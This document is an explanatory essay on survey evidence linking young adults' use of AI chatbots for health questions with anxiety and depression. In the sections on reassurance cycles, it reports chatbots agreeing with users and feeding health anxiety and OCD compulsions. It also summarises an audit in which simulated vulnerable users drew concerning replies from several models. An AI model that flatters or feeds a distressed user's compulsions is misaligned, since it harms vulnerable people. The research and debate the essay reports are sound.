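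*Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students* (Sari, İmrek and Tufan, 2026) found no stable link between how often students used AI and a combined score for depression, anxiety and stress. The researchers invited all 1,275 students at a Turkish medical school in April 2026, and 249 responded. Their result is much weaker evidence because nearly 96% of the respondents used AI and half used it daily, leaving few light users to compare with the rest.

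How often the students used AI accounted for 1.6% of the variation in their distress, which chance could easily produce in so small a sample. In the survey of 20,847 adults, the gap between daily users and others accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in depression scores. So the medical school survey could fail to confirm a link several times stronger than the one Perlis and colleagues found.

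Neither survey measured the use of AI specifically for health questions or help with mental health, so they are limited evidence against the Florida study. But they are evidence against the broader idea that people who use AI a lot are generally more distressed.

### Comparing the sizes of the links

The table sets the links side by side, from the broadest kind of AI use to the narrowest.

| Survey | People | AI use | Distress | Odds ratio |
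|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | 20,847 US adults | Daily, for any purpose | Depression | 1.29 |
| University of Florida | Nearly 100,000 young adults | Health questions | Depression | 1.46 |
| | | | Anxiety | 1.52 |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49 | Mental health support, at least weekly | Depression or anxiety | 1.71 |
| Allem and colleagues, from 24 Канал | 1,500 Americans aged 18–24 | Mental health support, recently | Anxiety | 1.88 |
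| | | | Depression | 2.29 |
| Liu and colleagues, from Mass General Brigham | 675 US students | Mental health support | Severe anxiety; moderate or severe depression | About 2 |
| Hadar Shoval and colleagues, from Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Mental health support | Severe distress | About 2 (calculated from percentages) |

If 40% of the comparison group screened positive, an odds ratio of 1.29 would mean that 46% of the AI users did, and an odds ratio of 2.29 would mean 60%.

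Surveys about mental health support should show a stronger link than surveys about health questions in general. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey that asked about advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". Someone who seldom feels that way has few occasions to seek such help, but might still ask about a physical problem such as a rash.

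A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of people who screen positive have a worry they would like to discuss, compared with 50% of those who screen negative, and 35% of the people with a worry in each group take it to a chatbot. Then 28% of those who screen positive and 17.5% of those who screen negative use AI for support, an odds ratio of 1.83, even though in this example AI doesn't affect anyone's mood and distressed people don't particularly prefer it.

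The odds ratios fall in the expected order, with every one for mental health support higher than both Florida figures, and those higher than the one for AI use in general. These comparisons are limited, though, because the confidence interval for Ueda and colleagues' odds ratio includes both Florida figures, and the surveys differ in their questionnaires, age groups and adjustments. Liu and colleagues probably compared students who had moderate or severe symptoms with those who had few or none, which tends to give a higher ratio than dividing everyone at a single cut-off.

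Comparisons within a single survey avoid most of these problems, and in the two available, the link varied with the type of use. Perlis and colleagues found a link for personal use but not for work or school, and Cao and colleagues found more symptoms with companionship but fewer with searching for information. A direct test would compare physical and mental health questions among the same people. The 2024–25 Healthy Minds questionnaire has separate items for the two, so researchers with access to those data could make this comparison.

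If the Florida survey's question about health included mental health, the students who used AI for mental health support could account for the whole link, even if asking about physical health had no connection with distress. In the KFF poll from early 2026, half of the adults who had asked AI about health had used it for mental health. Suppose the same was true of the Florida sample, and that 40% screened positive both among those who didn't ask AI about health and among those who asked only about physical health. If those who used AI for mental health had twice the odds of screening positive, as in the surveys of mental health support, 57% of them would do so. About 49% of everyone who asked AI about health would then screen positive, which gives an odds ratio of 1.42, close to the 1.44 and 1.45 that the Florida percentages give. The share using AI for mental health may have been lower in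 2023 and 2024, which would make the ratio smaller.

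## The view that distress comes first

The young adults in the Florida study who screened positive may have asked AI about their health because they were already anxious or depressed, which would explain the result without any harm from AI. Distress gives people more symptoms to wonder about. It also often goes with trouble getting professional care, and a chatbot is cheap and available at any hour. In the University of Florida's announcement, Zhai himself says that young people are turning to AI "when they feel worried or vulnerable".

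Half of the students who took the 2023–24 Healthy Minds survey had at some point been diagnosed with a mental disorder, and 54% had had counseling or therapy, the Healthy Minds Network reports. ChatGPT had been public for less than two years, so many of these problems must be older than it is. Many young people were therefore already distressed when ChatGPT appeared and could try it, though this doesn't explain why people who ask AI are more distressed than people who don't.

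Student mental health has also improved slightly while AI use has spread, with rates of depression and anxiety down a little in the latest Healthy Minds survey (Whitford, 2026, *Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly*). This is only weak evidence that AI is harmless. KFF found that monthly use of AI for health information rose by 12 percentage points among US adults between 2024 and 2026. Even if asking AI raised a person's chance of screening positive by nine points, the size of the Florida gap, the 12-point rise in use would add only about one point to the overall rate, which other changes in students' lives could easily offset.

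### Starting from anxiety instead of AI use

The Florida study compared the distress of people who did and did not ask AI about health. The preprint *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety* instead used students' anxiety scores to predict whether they used AI for health, and found that more anxious students were more likely to do so. More anxious students were also more likely to use professional mental health services, even among those who used AI. So anxious students don't seem to have been choosing AI instead of a professional, which is what one would expect if anxiety makes people look for help wherever they can find it.

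Factors other than distress also matter. Women were more likely than men to seek professional help but less likely to use AI for health, and students in science, technology and health fields used it more than those in the humanities and arts. Familiarity with the technology probably explains some of these differences.

It is tempting to think that the preprint tested whether anxiety leads to AI use, while the Florida study tested whether AI use leads to anxiety. In fact neither tested a direction. Imagine 1,000 young adults, 200 of whom have asked AI about health, and give the two groups the anxiety rates from the Florida study:

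| | Positive for anxiety | Negative for anxiety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked AI about health | 104 | 96 | 200 |
| Did not ask | 344 | 456 | 800 |
| Total | 448 | 552 | 1,000 |

With AI use as the predictor, we compare the rows, which gives the odds ratio of 1.44 calculated earlier. With anxiety as the predictor, we compare the columns. The odds of having asked AI are 104/344 among those who screened positive and 96/456 among the rest, and the first divided by the second is again 1.44. Both calculations reduce to the same fraction:

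$$\frac{104 \times 456}{96 \times 344} = 1.44$$

The ratio of probabilities does change when the comparison is reversed. People who asked AI are 1.21 times as likely to be anxious, while anxious people are 1.33 times as likely to have asked. The ratios differ only because more people in this example screen positive than ask AI, so the difference is not evidence about cause.

*Key Measures in Epidemiology* points out that this symmetry is useful in case-control studies, where researchers choose people with and without a disease and then compare what they were exposed to. *Biostatistics* describes a study of 607 patients with cataracts and 2,011 without, which recorded who had diabetes. The odds ratio is 2.29 whichever condition is treated as the outcome. Concluding that diabetes leads to cataracts requires medical knowledge from outside the table.

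When the regressions adjust for age, sex and other factors, the two odds ratios no longer have to match exactly, because the models differ slightly. But the preprint and the Florida study still support each other only on whether a link exists, not on its direction.

The table shows that the distress-first view requires only a small assumption. About 23% of the anxious group asked AI, compared with 17% of the others, so the whole link would be explained if six in every 100 anxious young adults asked AI because of their anxiety. For AI to be the cause, asking it would have to have pushed nine in every 100 people who asked over the screening threshold. That is a larger assumption, because it takes much less to make an anxious person type a question than to make a calm person anxious. The six-in-100 figure does, however, depend on the assumption that a fifth of the group had asked AI.

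### How distress creates health questions

Anxiety affects the body as well as the mind. When the brain registers a threat, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, and the heart beats faster and harder, which people can feel as palpitations. Breathing speeds up too. If the body doesn't need the extra air, the level of carbon dioxide in the blood falls, which can cause dizziness, tingling fingers and a tight chest. Tense muscles ache, and the gut often reacts with nausea or diarrhea. Someone who doesn't recognize these sensations as anxiety could reasonably suspect a heart problem.

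The symptoms of depression are less dramatic but prompt just as many questions. Depression disturbs sleep and appetite, and it can leave people exhausted for weeks or aching for no obvious reason. A student who asks ChatGPT "why am I always tired" may be describing depression without knowing it, and would probably count this as a question about physical health.

In a survey West Health ran with Gallup, 58% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had asked about physical symptoms, and 46% had asked about medication side effects. Raynes and Maese report these results in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

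Side effects from psychiatric medication give distressed students another reason to ask AI about their health. In the Healthy Minds survey, 43% of students who screened positive for depression or anxiety had taken such medication in the past year, compared with 31% of all students. These figures imply a rate of about 20% among students who screened negative, so distressed students were about twice as likely to have taken a drug they might have questions about.

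The distress-first view can therefore explain the Florida link even if the survey asked only about physical health. It explains depression without anxiety less well, since depression often makes people less motivated to look things up. But most students who screen positive for one also screen positive for the other, so the link with depression could come largely from people who are also anxious.

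### Why they might ask AI and not a person

Many distressed students get professional help, but many don't. In 2023–24, 61% of the Healthy Minds respondents who screened positive had received therapy or medication in the past year, which leaves 39% who had received neither. The survey also asked all students what had caused them to get less help than they otherwise would have:

| Reason | Share of all students |
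|---|---|
| Not enough time | 24% |
| Cost or insurance | 22% |
| Prefer to cope alone or with family and friends | 19% |
| Not sure where to go | 14% |
| Hard to find an appointment | 9% |
| Providers don't understand them | 8% |
| Privacy | 4% |

The shares are presumably higher among students who wanted help, since 34% of students said they had no need for services. A chatbot removes most of these obstacles, or at least appears to. Using one takes minutes, requires no appointment and is often free.

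The survey covered stigma separately from the list. Only 7% of students said they would think less of someone who had received mental health treatment, but 41% believed that most people would. That belief gives students a reason to avoid the counseling center, even if almost nobody on campus would judge them.

Few students in the Healthy Minds table mentioned privacy. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* gives much higher figures for young people's reasons for not getting treatment: 57% worried that their information wouldn't stay private, 63% worried about what people would think, and 87% thought they should be able to cope on their own. The two sources probably cover different groups, since the Jed Foundation's figures seem to describe young people who went without treatment, while the Healthy Minds table covers everyone.

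Most adults who use AI for health give a more mundane reason. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 65% of them said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Those 36% probably meant that they didn't have to say something embarrassing to another person, rather than that their data was safe, because about three-quarters of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

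Of these users, 19% said cost was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%, so difficulty getting care matters more in the age group the Florida study covered.

Some evidence suggests that people with less access to care use AI more for their mental health. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had done so in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, and that Black and Hispanic adults did so more than white adults. After adjusting for income, symptoms and other factors, Ueda and colleagues found that Black respondents had about twice the odds of white respondents of using AI this way, and Hispanic respondents had 1.4 times the odds. This racial pattern fits a Healthy Minds finding, reported in LearningWell's *A Promising Trend*, that white students who screened positive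 were more likely to get clinical treatment than Black, Hispanic or Asian students with similar symptoms.

But access can't be the main reason people ask AI about health in general. In the KFF poll, use of AI for physical health did not differ by insurance or race. Pew Research Center found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly used them because they couldn't afford a doctor. Even for mental health support, Ueda and colleagues found no clear difference by income, and people outside the labor force had half the odds of using AI for this purpose.

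None of these polls separately reports distressed users' reasons for using AI. They show that AI has advantages that would appeal to a distressed person, but not that distressed people care about those advantages more than others do.

### Most people still prefer human help

The survey by Ueda and colleagues provides evidence against a stronger version of this view, that distressed people prefer AI to human help. They asked each respondent to imagine having either a mental health concern or suicidal thoughts. Respondents then rated seeking help from a professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as "useless–useful", each on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated professionals 1.7 points higher for a mental health concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. Both differences are very large, at well over one standard deviation.

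People who had thought about suicide in the past year and people who had been in counseling rated AI about the same as others did. People who used AI for support liked it more than non-users did, but their opinion of human professionals was no lower. So people don't seem to turn to chatbots because they are disappointed with therapists. Only the heavy users rated AI and human professionals about equally for a mental health concern, and just 56 of them answered that version of the question.

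In a typical week, 35% of respondents used AI for support, but only 19% named a generative AI tool among the places they usually turn to, fewer than named counselors, search engines or social media. Many people therefore use AI without relying on it as a main source of help. Ueda and colleagues think people with symptoms probably use it more because they have more concerns to discuss and because it is available immediately when symptoms flare up. Their data fit this explanation better than the idea that distress makes people prefer AI.

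Other surveys suggest that most distressed young people don't use AI for support. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) puts the share who do at 12% among those who report mental health struggles, and Whitford reports that 7% of all college students use chatbots for counseling or emotional support. But the distress-first view doesn't require most distressed people to use AI. In the example above, six extra askers in every 100 were enough. Mass General Brigham also describes a finding by Liu and colleagues that severely distressed students were about twice as likely to use AI for mental health. This fits the distress-first view, though it would fit equally well if heavy use had made those students worse.

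### What should happen if this view is right

If distress comes first, distressed people should be more likely to start asking AI about health later. If AI causes the distress, people who ask it about health should become more distressed afterwards, even if they started out no worse than anyone else.

One result from Ueda and colleagues comes closer to testing this than any other single survey has. After adjusting for current symptoms, people who had stopped seeing a mental health professional had 1.91 times the odds of using AI for support, compared with people who had never seen one. Past counseling is a rough sign of past distress, and for many of these people it probably ended before chatbots existed. But it is also a sign of willingness to seek help, and some may have stopped seeing their therapist after they began using AI.

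PHQ-9 scores from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would allow a much better test, because ChatGPT could not have affected them. If young adults who scored high in 2021 were more likely to ask AI about health in 2024, their distress would have come before their use of the chatbot. If the link in 2024 then disappeared among people with similar 2021 scores, asking AI about health would explain little of their distress.

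That test can't rule out a lasting third factor, such as chronic illness, that causes both the high score in 2021 and the questions in 2024. Repeated surveys of the same people would help. If distress itself drives the questions, a person should ask AI more in the weeks after their mood worsens and less after it recovers, even though their chronic illness hasn't changed.

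## The view that repeated asking increases worry

Even if distress leads young adults to ask AI about their health, asking could make the distress worse. Zhai raises this possibility in the University of Florida's announcement, describing someone who is unsure about a symptom and asks a chatbot for reassurance. The answer raises more questions, so the person keeps asking. "That kind of repeated cycle could reinforce rumination, health anxiety or other distress," he said. Health anxiety is persistent, excessive worry about having or getting an illness.

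Clinical theory adds a step that Zhai doesn't mention, a short period of relief after each answer. The whole cycle would then go like this:

1. A person notices a symptom and doesn't know what it means.
2. They ask a chatbot.
3. The chatbot answers, often saying that the cause is probably harmless.
4. They feel better for a while.
5. A new doubt comes up, about the symptom or about the answer.
6. They ask again.

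The Florida study did not measure this cycle, and the university calls it only "one possible pattern". The case for it depends on research into anxiety disorders and web searches, and on a few recent studies of chatbots.

### Why relief can keep worry going

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a fear is unfounded. It is common in health anxiety and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that ease the distress (compulsions). Handwashing is the best-known compulsion, but asking a partner whether the door is really locked can also be one.

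Psychologists call actions like these safety behaviors. In *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) explain how these behaviors work in health anxiety. A person feels something ordinary, such as a flutter in the chest, and takes it as a sign of serious illness. Asking about it eases the anxiety, and that relief makes the person more likely to ask next time. This is negative reinforcement, in which the reward is the removal of something unpleasant.

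The relief from asking is short because each answer deals with only one doubt. The person asking also never learns that the fear would have faded without an answer. Golden and Aboujaoude, two clinicians who work with Stanford Medicine, proposed in 2026 that chatbots can hinder this learning by making it easy to avoid uncertainty.

Looking up symptoms often makes people feel worse, but they do it anyway. Schenkel and colleagues suggest that people keep searching because the results vary. Someone who has sometimes felt better after a search can expect to feel better eventually, and so keeps going after an alarming result. At the time of their paper, nobody had tested this idea by following the same people from one search to the next.

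Friends and relatives often supply the reassurance. Clinicians call this accommodation, and it tends to make OCD worse, according to Barkhuff's *Reassurance Robots* (2026). In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear while resisting the compulsion. Its success fits the theory that reassurance increases worry but doesn't prove it, because the exposure could also explain the improvement.

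A trial by Newby and McElroy, which Schenkel and colleagues describe, deals more directly with health searches. It tested an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy for health anxiety that included exercises for cutting down on health searches. For example, participants tracked how often they searched and the harm it did them, and tried searching less to see what happened. Problematic searching fell much more than in a control group that received something else, with a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The fall in searching also statistically accounted for part of the fall in health anxiety.

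This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search less. But the course also taught other skills, and people may have searched less because they had become less anxious. A trial that changed only the searching would be much stronger evidence.

### What happened with web search

People worried about this problem long before chatbots. Journalists coined the word "cyberchondria", which now usually means repeatedly searching online about health while growing more worried. The best-known early research is *Cyberchondria* (2008), by the Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz. They first compared how often web pages about a common symptom mentioned a serious cause and two harmless ones. For headache, the harmless causes were tension and caffeine withdrawal.

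| Symptom | Serious cause | Random sample of web pages | General search results | Results from a health site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumor | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the mentions of all three causes. A worried reader could easily mistake them for probabilities, but the actual probabilities are very different. About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumor in a given year, and about one in 55,000 develops ALS.

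White and Horvitz then examined 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. They found 11,158 sessions in which someone searched for one of 12 common symptoms, such as a headache or rash. In 5.3% of these sessions, the person went on to search for a serious illness or used more alarming words, which the researchers called escalation. In 7.4%, the person moved on to a harmless explanation.

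Both figures are too low, because the software recognized only certain pairs of symptoms and illnesses. When the researchers read 250 of the remaining sessions, they found that 17% contained an escalation and 11% a harmless explanation that the software had missed for this reason. The corrected figures are about 20% for escalation and 17% for harmless explanations, so both were common.

Whether a search escalated seems to have depended more on the person searching than on bad websites. Sessions that escalated included a larger share of medical pages from government, university and nonprofit sites than sessions that ended with a harmless explanation. Of the 700 people who had either kind of session, only 21 had both, although the 700 averaged about two such sessions each. Some people may be prone to escalate, or may have had symptoms that gave them good reason to.

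White and Horvitz couldn't tell whether anyone became more anxious, since a person might look up brain tumors out of curiosity. Laboratory experiments provide some of the missing evidence. Schenkel and colleagues describe one by Singh and Brown, in which about 60% of participants escalated during a health search. Of the health-anxious participants who escalated, 55% were more anxious afterwards, 28% felt the same and 17% were less anxious. The proportions were similar among participants with little health anxiety. But growing anxiety may have led people to escalate, so the experiment doesn't show that escalation caused the anxiety.

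Norr and colleagues controlled what people read, so their experiment is better evidence about cause. One group of students viewed medical pages that gave catastrophic explanations of bodily symptoms, and another viewed pages about general wellness. Those who saw the medical pages became more afraid of the physical symptoms of anxiety, but only if they were already bad at tolerating uncertainty. The experiment had just 52 participants and tested alarming content, not repeated asking.

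Larger bodies of research show that health-anxious people search more. McMullan, Berle and colleagues (2018) combined ten studies in *The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* and found a correlation of 0.34 between health anxiety and online health searching. In a later meta-analysis of 16 studies and 4,920 people, Wang, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share roughly 8% to 12% of their variation.

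The Florida percentages give an odds ratio of 1.44 for anxiety, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. The link with web searching is stronger, partly because it involves worry about health specifically and because those studies measured both searching and worry on scales instead of dividing people into two groups.

The correlation between health anxiety and cyberchondria is much higher, at 0.62 according to McMullan and colleagues and 0.63 according to Schenkel and colleagues. Citing these figures as evidence that searching is harmful is close to circular, because the usual cyberchondria questionnaire includes questions about whether searching causes stress, worry and panic. People with health anxiety would score high on it almost by definition.

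Eighteen of the 20 studies that McMullan and colleagues included were cross-sectional, so, like the Florida study, they do not establish the direction of the link.

### How a conversation differs from a list of links

A search engine gives the same kind of response to everyone who types "headache", while a chatbot can take account of the user's age, sleep and last meal, and then answer follow-up questions about any of them. This should make its answers more useful, but it also means that almost any leftover doubt can become another question. One person with OCD, whose post Barkhuff paraphrases, found reassurance on Google too, but said that it didn't get into specifics as ChatGPT does.

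Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Golden argues that this is by design, and that they usually end a reply by inviting the user to continue. A user with health anxiety who asks "it's nothing, right?" may get the comfort they want, while one who insists that something feels wrong may get replies that give the fear more and more weight.

Chatbots usually sound confident, and Zhai thinks this makes them persuasive even when they are wrong. In an experiment by Baumgartner and Hartmann, described by Schenkel and colleagues, participants read about an invented bacterial disease with ordinary symptoms such as stomach pain. The text increased worry among health-anxious readers, but only if they thought it trustworthy. If people trust chatbots more than websites, alarming answers from a chatbot should frighten them more than alarming web pages do.

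It's not clear that people trust chatbots more than search engines. A US survey, *Laypeople's use of and attitudes toward large language models and search engines* (2025), found no difference in trust. Respondents saw chatbots as more human and less biased, but less useful.

The most important difference between a chatbot and a friend may be that the chatbot is always available and will answer the same question any number of times. A friend who has heard the same worry five times will eventually say so. Several people in Barkhuff's sample had turned to AI for this reason. One participant thought their friends believed they were getting better, when they had only started taking their worries to ChatGPT instead of to them. The people most likely to notice a problem may therefore stop seeing it.

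An invented example shows how these features could work together. Maya, a 20-year-old student, has had a twitching eyelid for three days. She asks a chatbot whether it is serious. The chatbot replies that the cause is almost certainly tiredness, stress or caffeine, and that she should see a doctor if the twitching lasts several weeks or spreads. Maya is relieved and goes back to her essay.

Twenty minutes later, Maya feels a flicker in her calf and asks whether this counts as spreading. The chatbot says twitches in different places are common and usually harmless. She mentions she once read about ALS. It tells her ALS is very unlikely at her age and normally causes weakness, not just twitching, and offers to explain the difference. She squeezes a water bottle with each hand, decides the left is weaker, and asks about that.

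Everything the chatbot told Maya was reasonable. A responsible medical answer has to include the signs that would change the advice, but each sign gives an anxious person something to check. A doctor would face the same problem, but Maya couldn't ask a doctor four questions in half an hour, and a doctor could test her grip to answer her question.

### What studies of chatbots have found

Hardly any research has tested whether conversations like Maya's make people more anxious. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots might cause cyberchondria, states that there is no direct evidence yet that they do.

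Barkhuff's study shows that some people do repeatedly ask chatbots for reassurance. She analyzed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD, and 31 described compulsions involving AI. Most of these were about seeking reassurance, confessing or getting help with decisions. One person who was worried about being pregnant kept asking AI for reassurance. Another had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT this way and wondered whether it was the cause.

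The posts can't show how common this is. Barkhuff coded them alone, and she found them by searching for mentions of AI in a forum where people discuss their compulsions. If a chatbot settled someone's question, they would have little reason to write about it there. Even so, one person said AI reassurance always helped them out of a spiral.

Clinicians report similar cases. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one patient who relied heavily on AI, including for reassurance. In an interview with Crisis Now, Aboujaoude said that general-purpose chatbots seemed to reinforce anxiety in patients at Stanford's OCD clinic, and in some cases perhaps cause new symptoms. Specialists are well placed to notice a new pattern, but they mostly see people who are already unwell. Golden also discloses a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that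 sells a purpose-built AI wellness product to colleges.

The most systematic evidence concerns chatbots rather than their users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play people with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, including OCD. Each simulated user wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or approval for something risky, and tried to draw unsafe replies from the chatbot. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1. Another AI model scored how concerning each reply was.

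The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, as we would expect from Zhai's cycle. But they were least concerning for simulated users with OCD and for those who wanted reassurance. They were much more concerning for several other groups, most of all users with psychosis or mania.

That result offers limited comfort because reassurance does its harm through repetition over weeks, which a ten-turn conversation can't capture. Each reassuring reply may also look kind and sensible when scored separately, as the replies to Maya would. In addition, none of the simulated users had health anxiety specifically.

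Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were safer too, so a company could probably interrupt some of these spirals by catching them early. One person in Barkhuff's sample reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, although another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions.

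### Can people spot the mistakes?

Zhai's second concern, separate from the cycle, is that young people may struggle to notice an incorrect statement "when it is blended into an otherwise plausible response". This seems likely, since people usually ask about a symptom because they don't know the answer. The evidence mostly supports him, although little of it is about young people and their own symptoms.

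The best-known evidence comes from a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors helped write ten medical scenarios, and members of the public had to decide what to do about them. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that people who used chatbots made no better decisions than people who used other methods. The comparison group mainly used Google, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

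The trial shows that access to a chatbot didn't help people decide, but it doesn't show that this was because they missed its mistakes. They could also have left out an important symptom or ignored good advice. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Star, notes that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health. This matters a great deal for the question of worry, because people are unlikely to worry about the trial's invented symptoms as they would about their own.

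*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how physicians and laypeople judge chatbots' answers to questions a patient might ask. Five physicians and ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in quality and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy. The laypeople liked all three about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate, but they put more trust in the Gemini answers that the physicians rated as accurate.

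Ten people are far too few to represent the public. The physicians also flagged invented content in less than 1% of cases for each chatbot, so there were few mistakes to find. Most of what the laypeople missed was the difference between good answers and better ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each assessed 16 skin cases with help from an AI model. The researchers deliberately included some cases in which the model's answer and citations were wrong, and didn't tell the physicians. As the title indicates, the model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. If trained doctors do this in a field they know, students with no medical training are unlikely to do better.

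People may also judge advice by whether it sounds right to them. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports on an experiment in which how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI. Anxious people often feel that something is wrong, so alarming advice may sound right to them.

How much this matters depends on how often chatbots are wrong, which has changed quickly. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) tested several models on everyday health questions from students and staff at a university. ChatGPT-4o was right about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for Llama3-8b, a much smaller model. The models in the Oxford trial were old by the time the results appeared. OpenAI told The Star that it had since retired the model it supplied, and that the models behind ChatGPT were now significantly better at health questions.

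Better models should cause fewer false alarms, and only errors that make a problem sound worse than it is would help to explain the Florida link. Other errors may leave people calmer but in danger, for example when a chatbot tells a student with appendicitis that they have indigestion. Zhai's cycle can happen without any errors, so greater accuracy won't necessarily stop it.

### When an answer ends the worry

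Most people who look up a symptom don't search for hours. In interviews that Schenkel and colleagues reviewed, health-anxious people said they stopped searching once they found a harmless explanation or a remedy, but kept going when the information was conflicting, confusing or frightening. A chatbot that gives one clear and accurate answer might therefore end more worries than a page of links to conflicting information.

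There is a little evidence that asking a chatbot causes less worry than using a search engine. In the 2025 survey that compared the two, people reported fewer negative feelings with chatbots. But they may have asked each one different questions, so the survey doesn't show that the same question would cause less worry with a chatbot.

In surveys, people who search the web about their health also report relief at least as often as alarm. White and Horvitz (2009), in *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, surveyed people about their own searches. According to Schenkel and colleagues, 50% had become less anxious as a result and 39% more anxious. In a survey by Fergus and Dolan, 41% felt less anxious about their health after searching and 31% felt more anxious.

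In a study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues, 71% of people with low health anxiety felt the same or better during and after searching for health information, compared with 33% of those with high health anxiety. A review by Brown and colleagues, *Online health research and health anxiety*, concludes that looking up health information can relieve anxiety but can also cause alarm and become compulsive.

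Relief is hard to interpret, though, because it appears in both accounts. Someone who feels better and forgets about the symptom has benefited, but someone who feels better and asks again an hour later may be in the cycle. A survey of how people felt immediately afterwards would count both as helped. Zhai suggests that young people notice whether an answer leaves them able to take a sensible next step or wanting to ask the same thing again.

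### How much of the Florida link this could explain

The cycle would be too rare to explain the Florida results if it affected only people with a disorder. White and Horvitz cite estimates that 1% to 5% of people have hypochondria, an older name for severe health anxiety, and Barkhuff puts the share who ever have OCD at 2.3%. Together that is at most about seven people in 100, even if no one has both. The gap in the Florida study was nine in 100, and many people with these conditions would screen positive for anxiety whether or not they used AI. People with these conditions may be more common among those who ask AI about health, but then their distress probably began before they asked.

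So the cycle would also have to affect people with ordinary worries. Golden thinks it does, because nearly everyone wants certainty when in doubt. But if asking AI affects people the way searching the web does, it makes some of these people feel worse and at least as many feel better, so the average effect could be close to zero.

The link with depression is another difficulty for this view, because repeated checking should increase anxiety more than depression. Schenkel and colleagues report that in the study that introduced the main cyberchondria questionnaire, scores correlated at 0.43 with anxiety but only 0.24 with depression. Yet the gap in the Florida study was nine points for both. The overlap between the two conditions would narrow the difference, and Zhai's cycle includes rumination, which is common in depression. Still, a cycle of health worry should probably have produced a larger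 gap for anxiety than for depression.

There is also little evidence so far that AI use comes before distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. However, depending on AI is not the same as asking it about symptoms, and the cycle could still seriously harm a minority, including people like Maya, whatever the average effect on 100,000 young adults.

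## The view that something else explains the link

Asking AI about health and feeling anxious could go together even if neither affects the other. A student with Crohn's disease has more medical questions than her roommate and more reason to be unhappy, and she would be just as unhappy if ChatGPT didn't exist. If enough people who ask AI about health are like her, the Florida study would still have found a link.

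The link is modest enough that something else could plausibly explain it. Several ordinary differences between the two groups could add up to a gap of nine points. The University of Florida names only age, race and ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status among the factors the researchers adjusted for, which leaves out some other obvious explanations.

### The main candidates

Physical illness is the most likely alternative explanation, and it would make the link look stronger than it is. Suppose 40% of those who ask AI about health have a chronic illness, compared with 20% of those who don't, and that ill people are 1.5 times as likely as healthy people to screen positive for anxiety. Illness alone would then make askers 1.09 times as likely as non-askers to screen positive. The ratio in the Florida study was 1.21, so illness would explain a little less than half of the link.

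Researchers can adjust for illness if the survey covered it. The 2024–25 Healthy Minds Network questionnaire includes a question on whether students have ever been diagnosed with a chronic disease that needed ongoing treatment, and lists eleven diseases, from asthma to cancer. But that question misses people who are ill and don't yet know why. A student with three months of unexplained stomach pain probably has more questions for a chatbot than one who has managed her asthma since childhood.

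Disability probably affects the link in the same direction, but adjusting for it is awkward because the questionnaire's list of disabilities includes psychological conditions. Adjusting for the whole list would partly mean adjusting for anxiety and depression themselves, which would shrink the link even if other disabilities did not explain it.

People who already use AI for other things, such as writing essays, must be much more likely to ask it about their health. General AI use is less strongly linked to distress. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily users were 1.24 times as likely as everyone else to screen positive for depression. If 40% of people who ask AI about health use it daily, compared with 8% of those who don't ask, daily use alone would make the first group only 1.07 times as likely as the second to screen positive.

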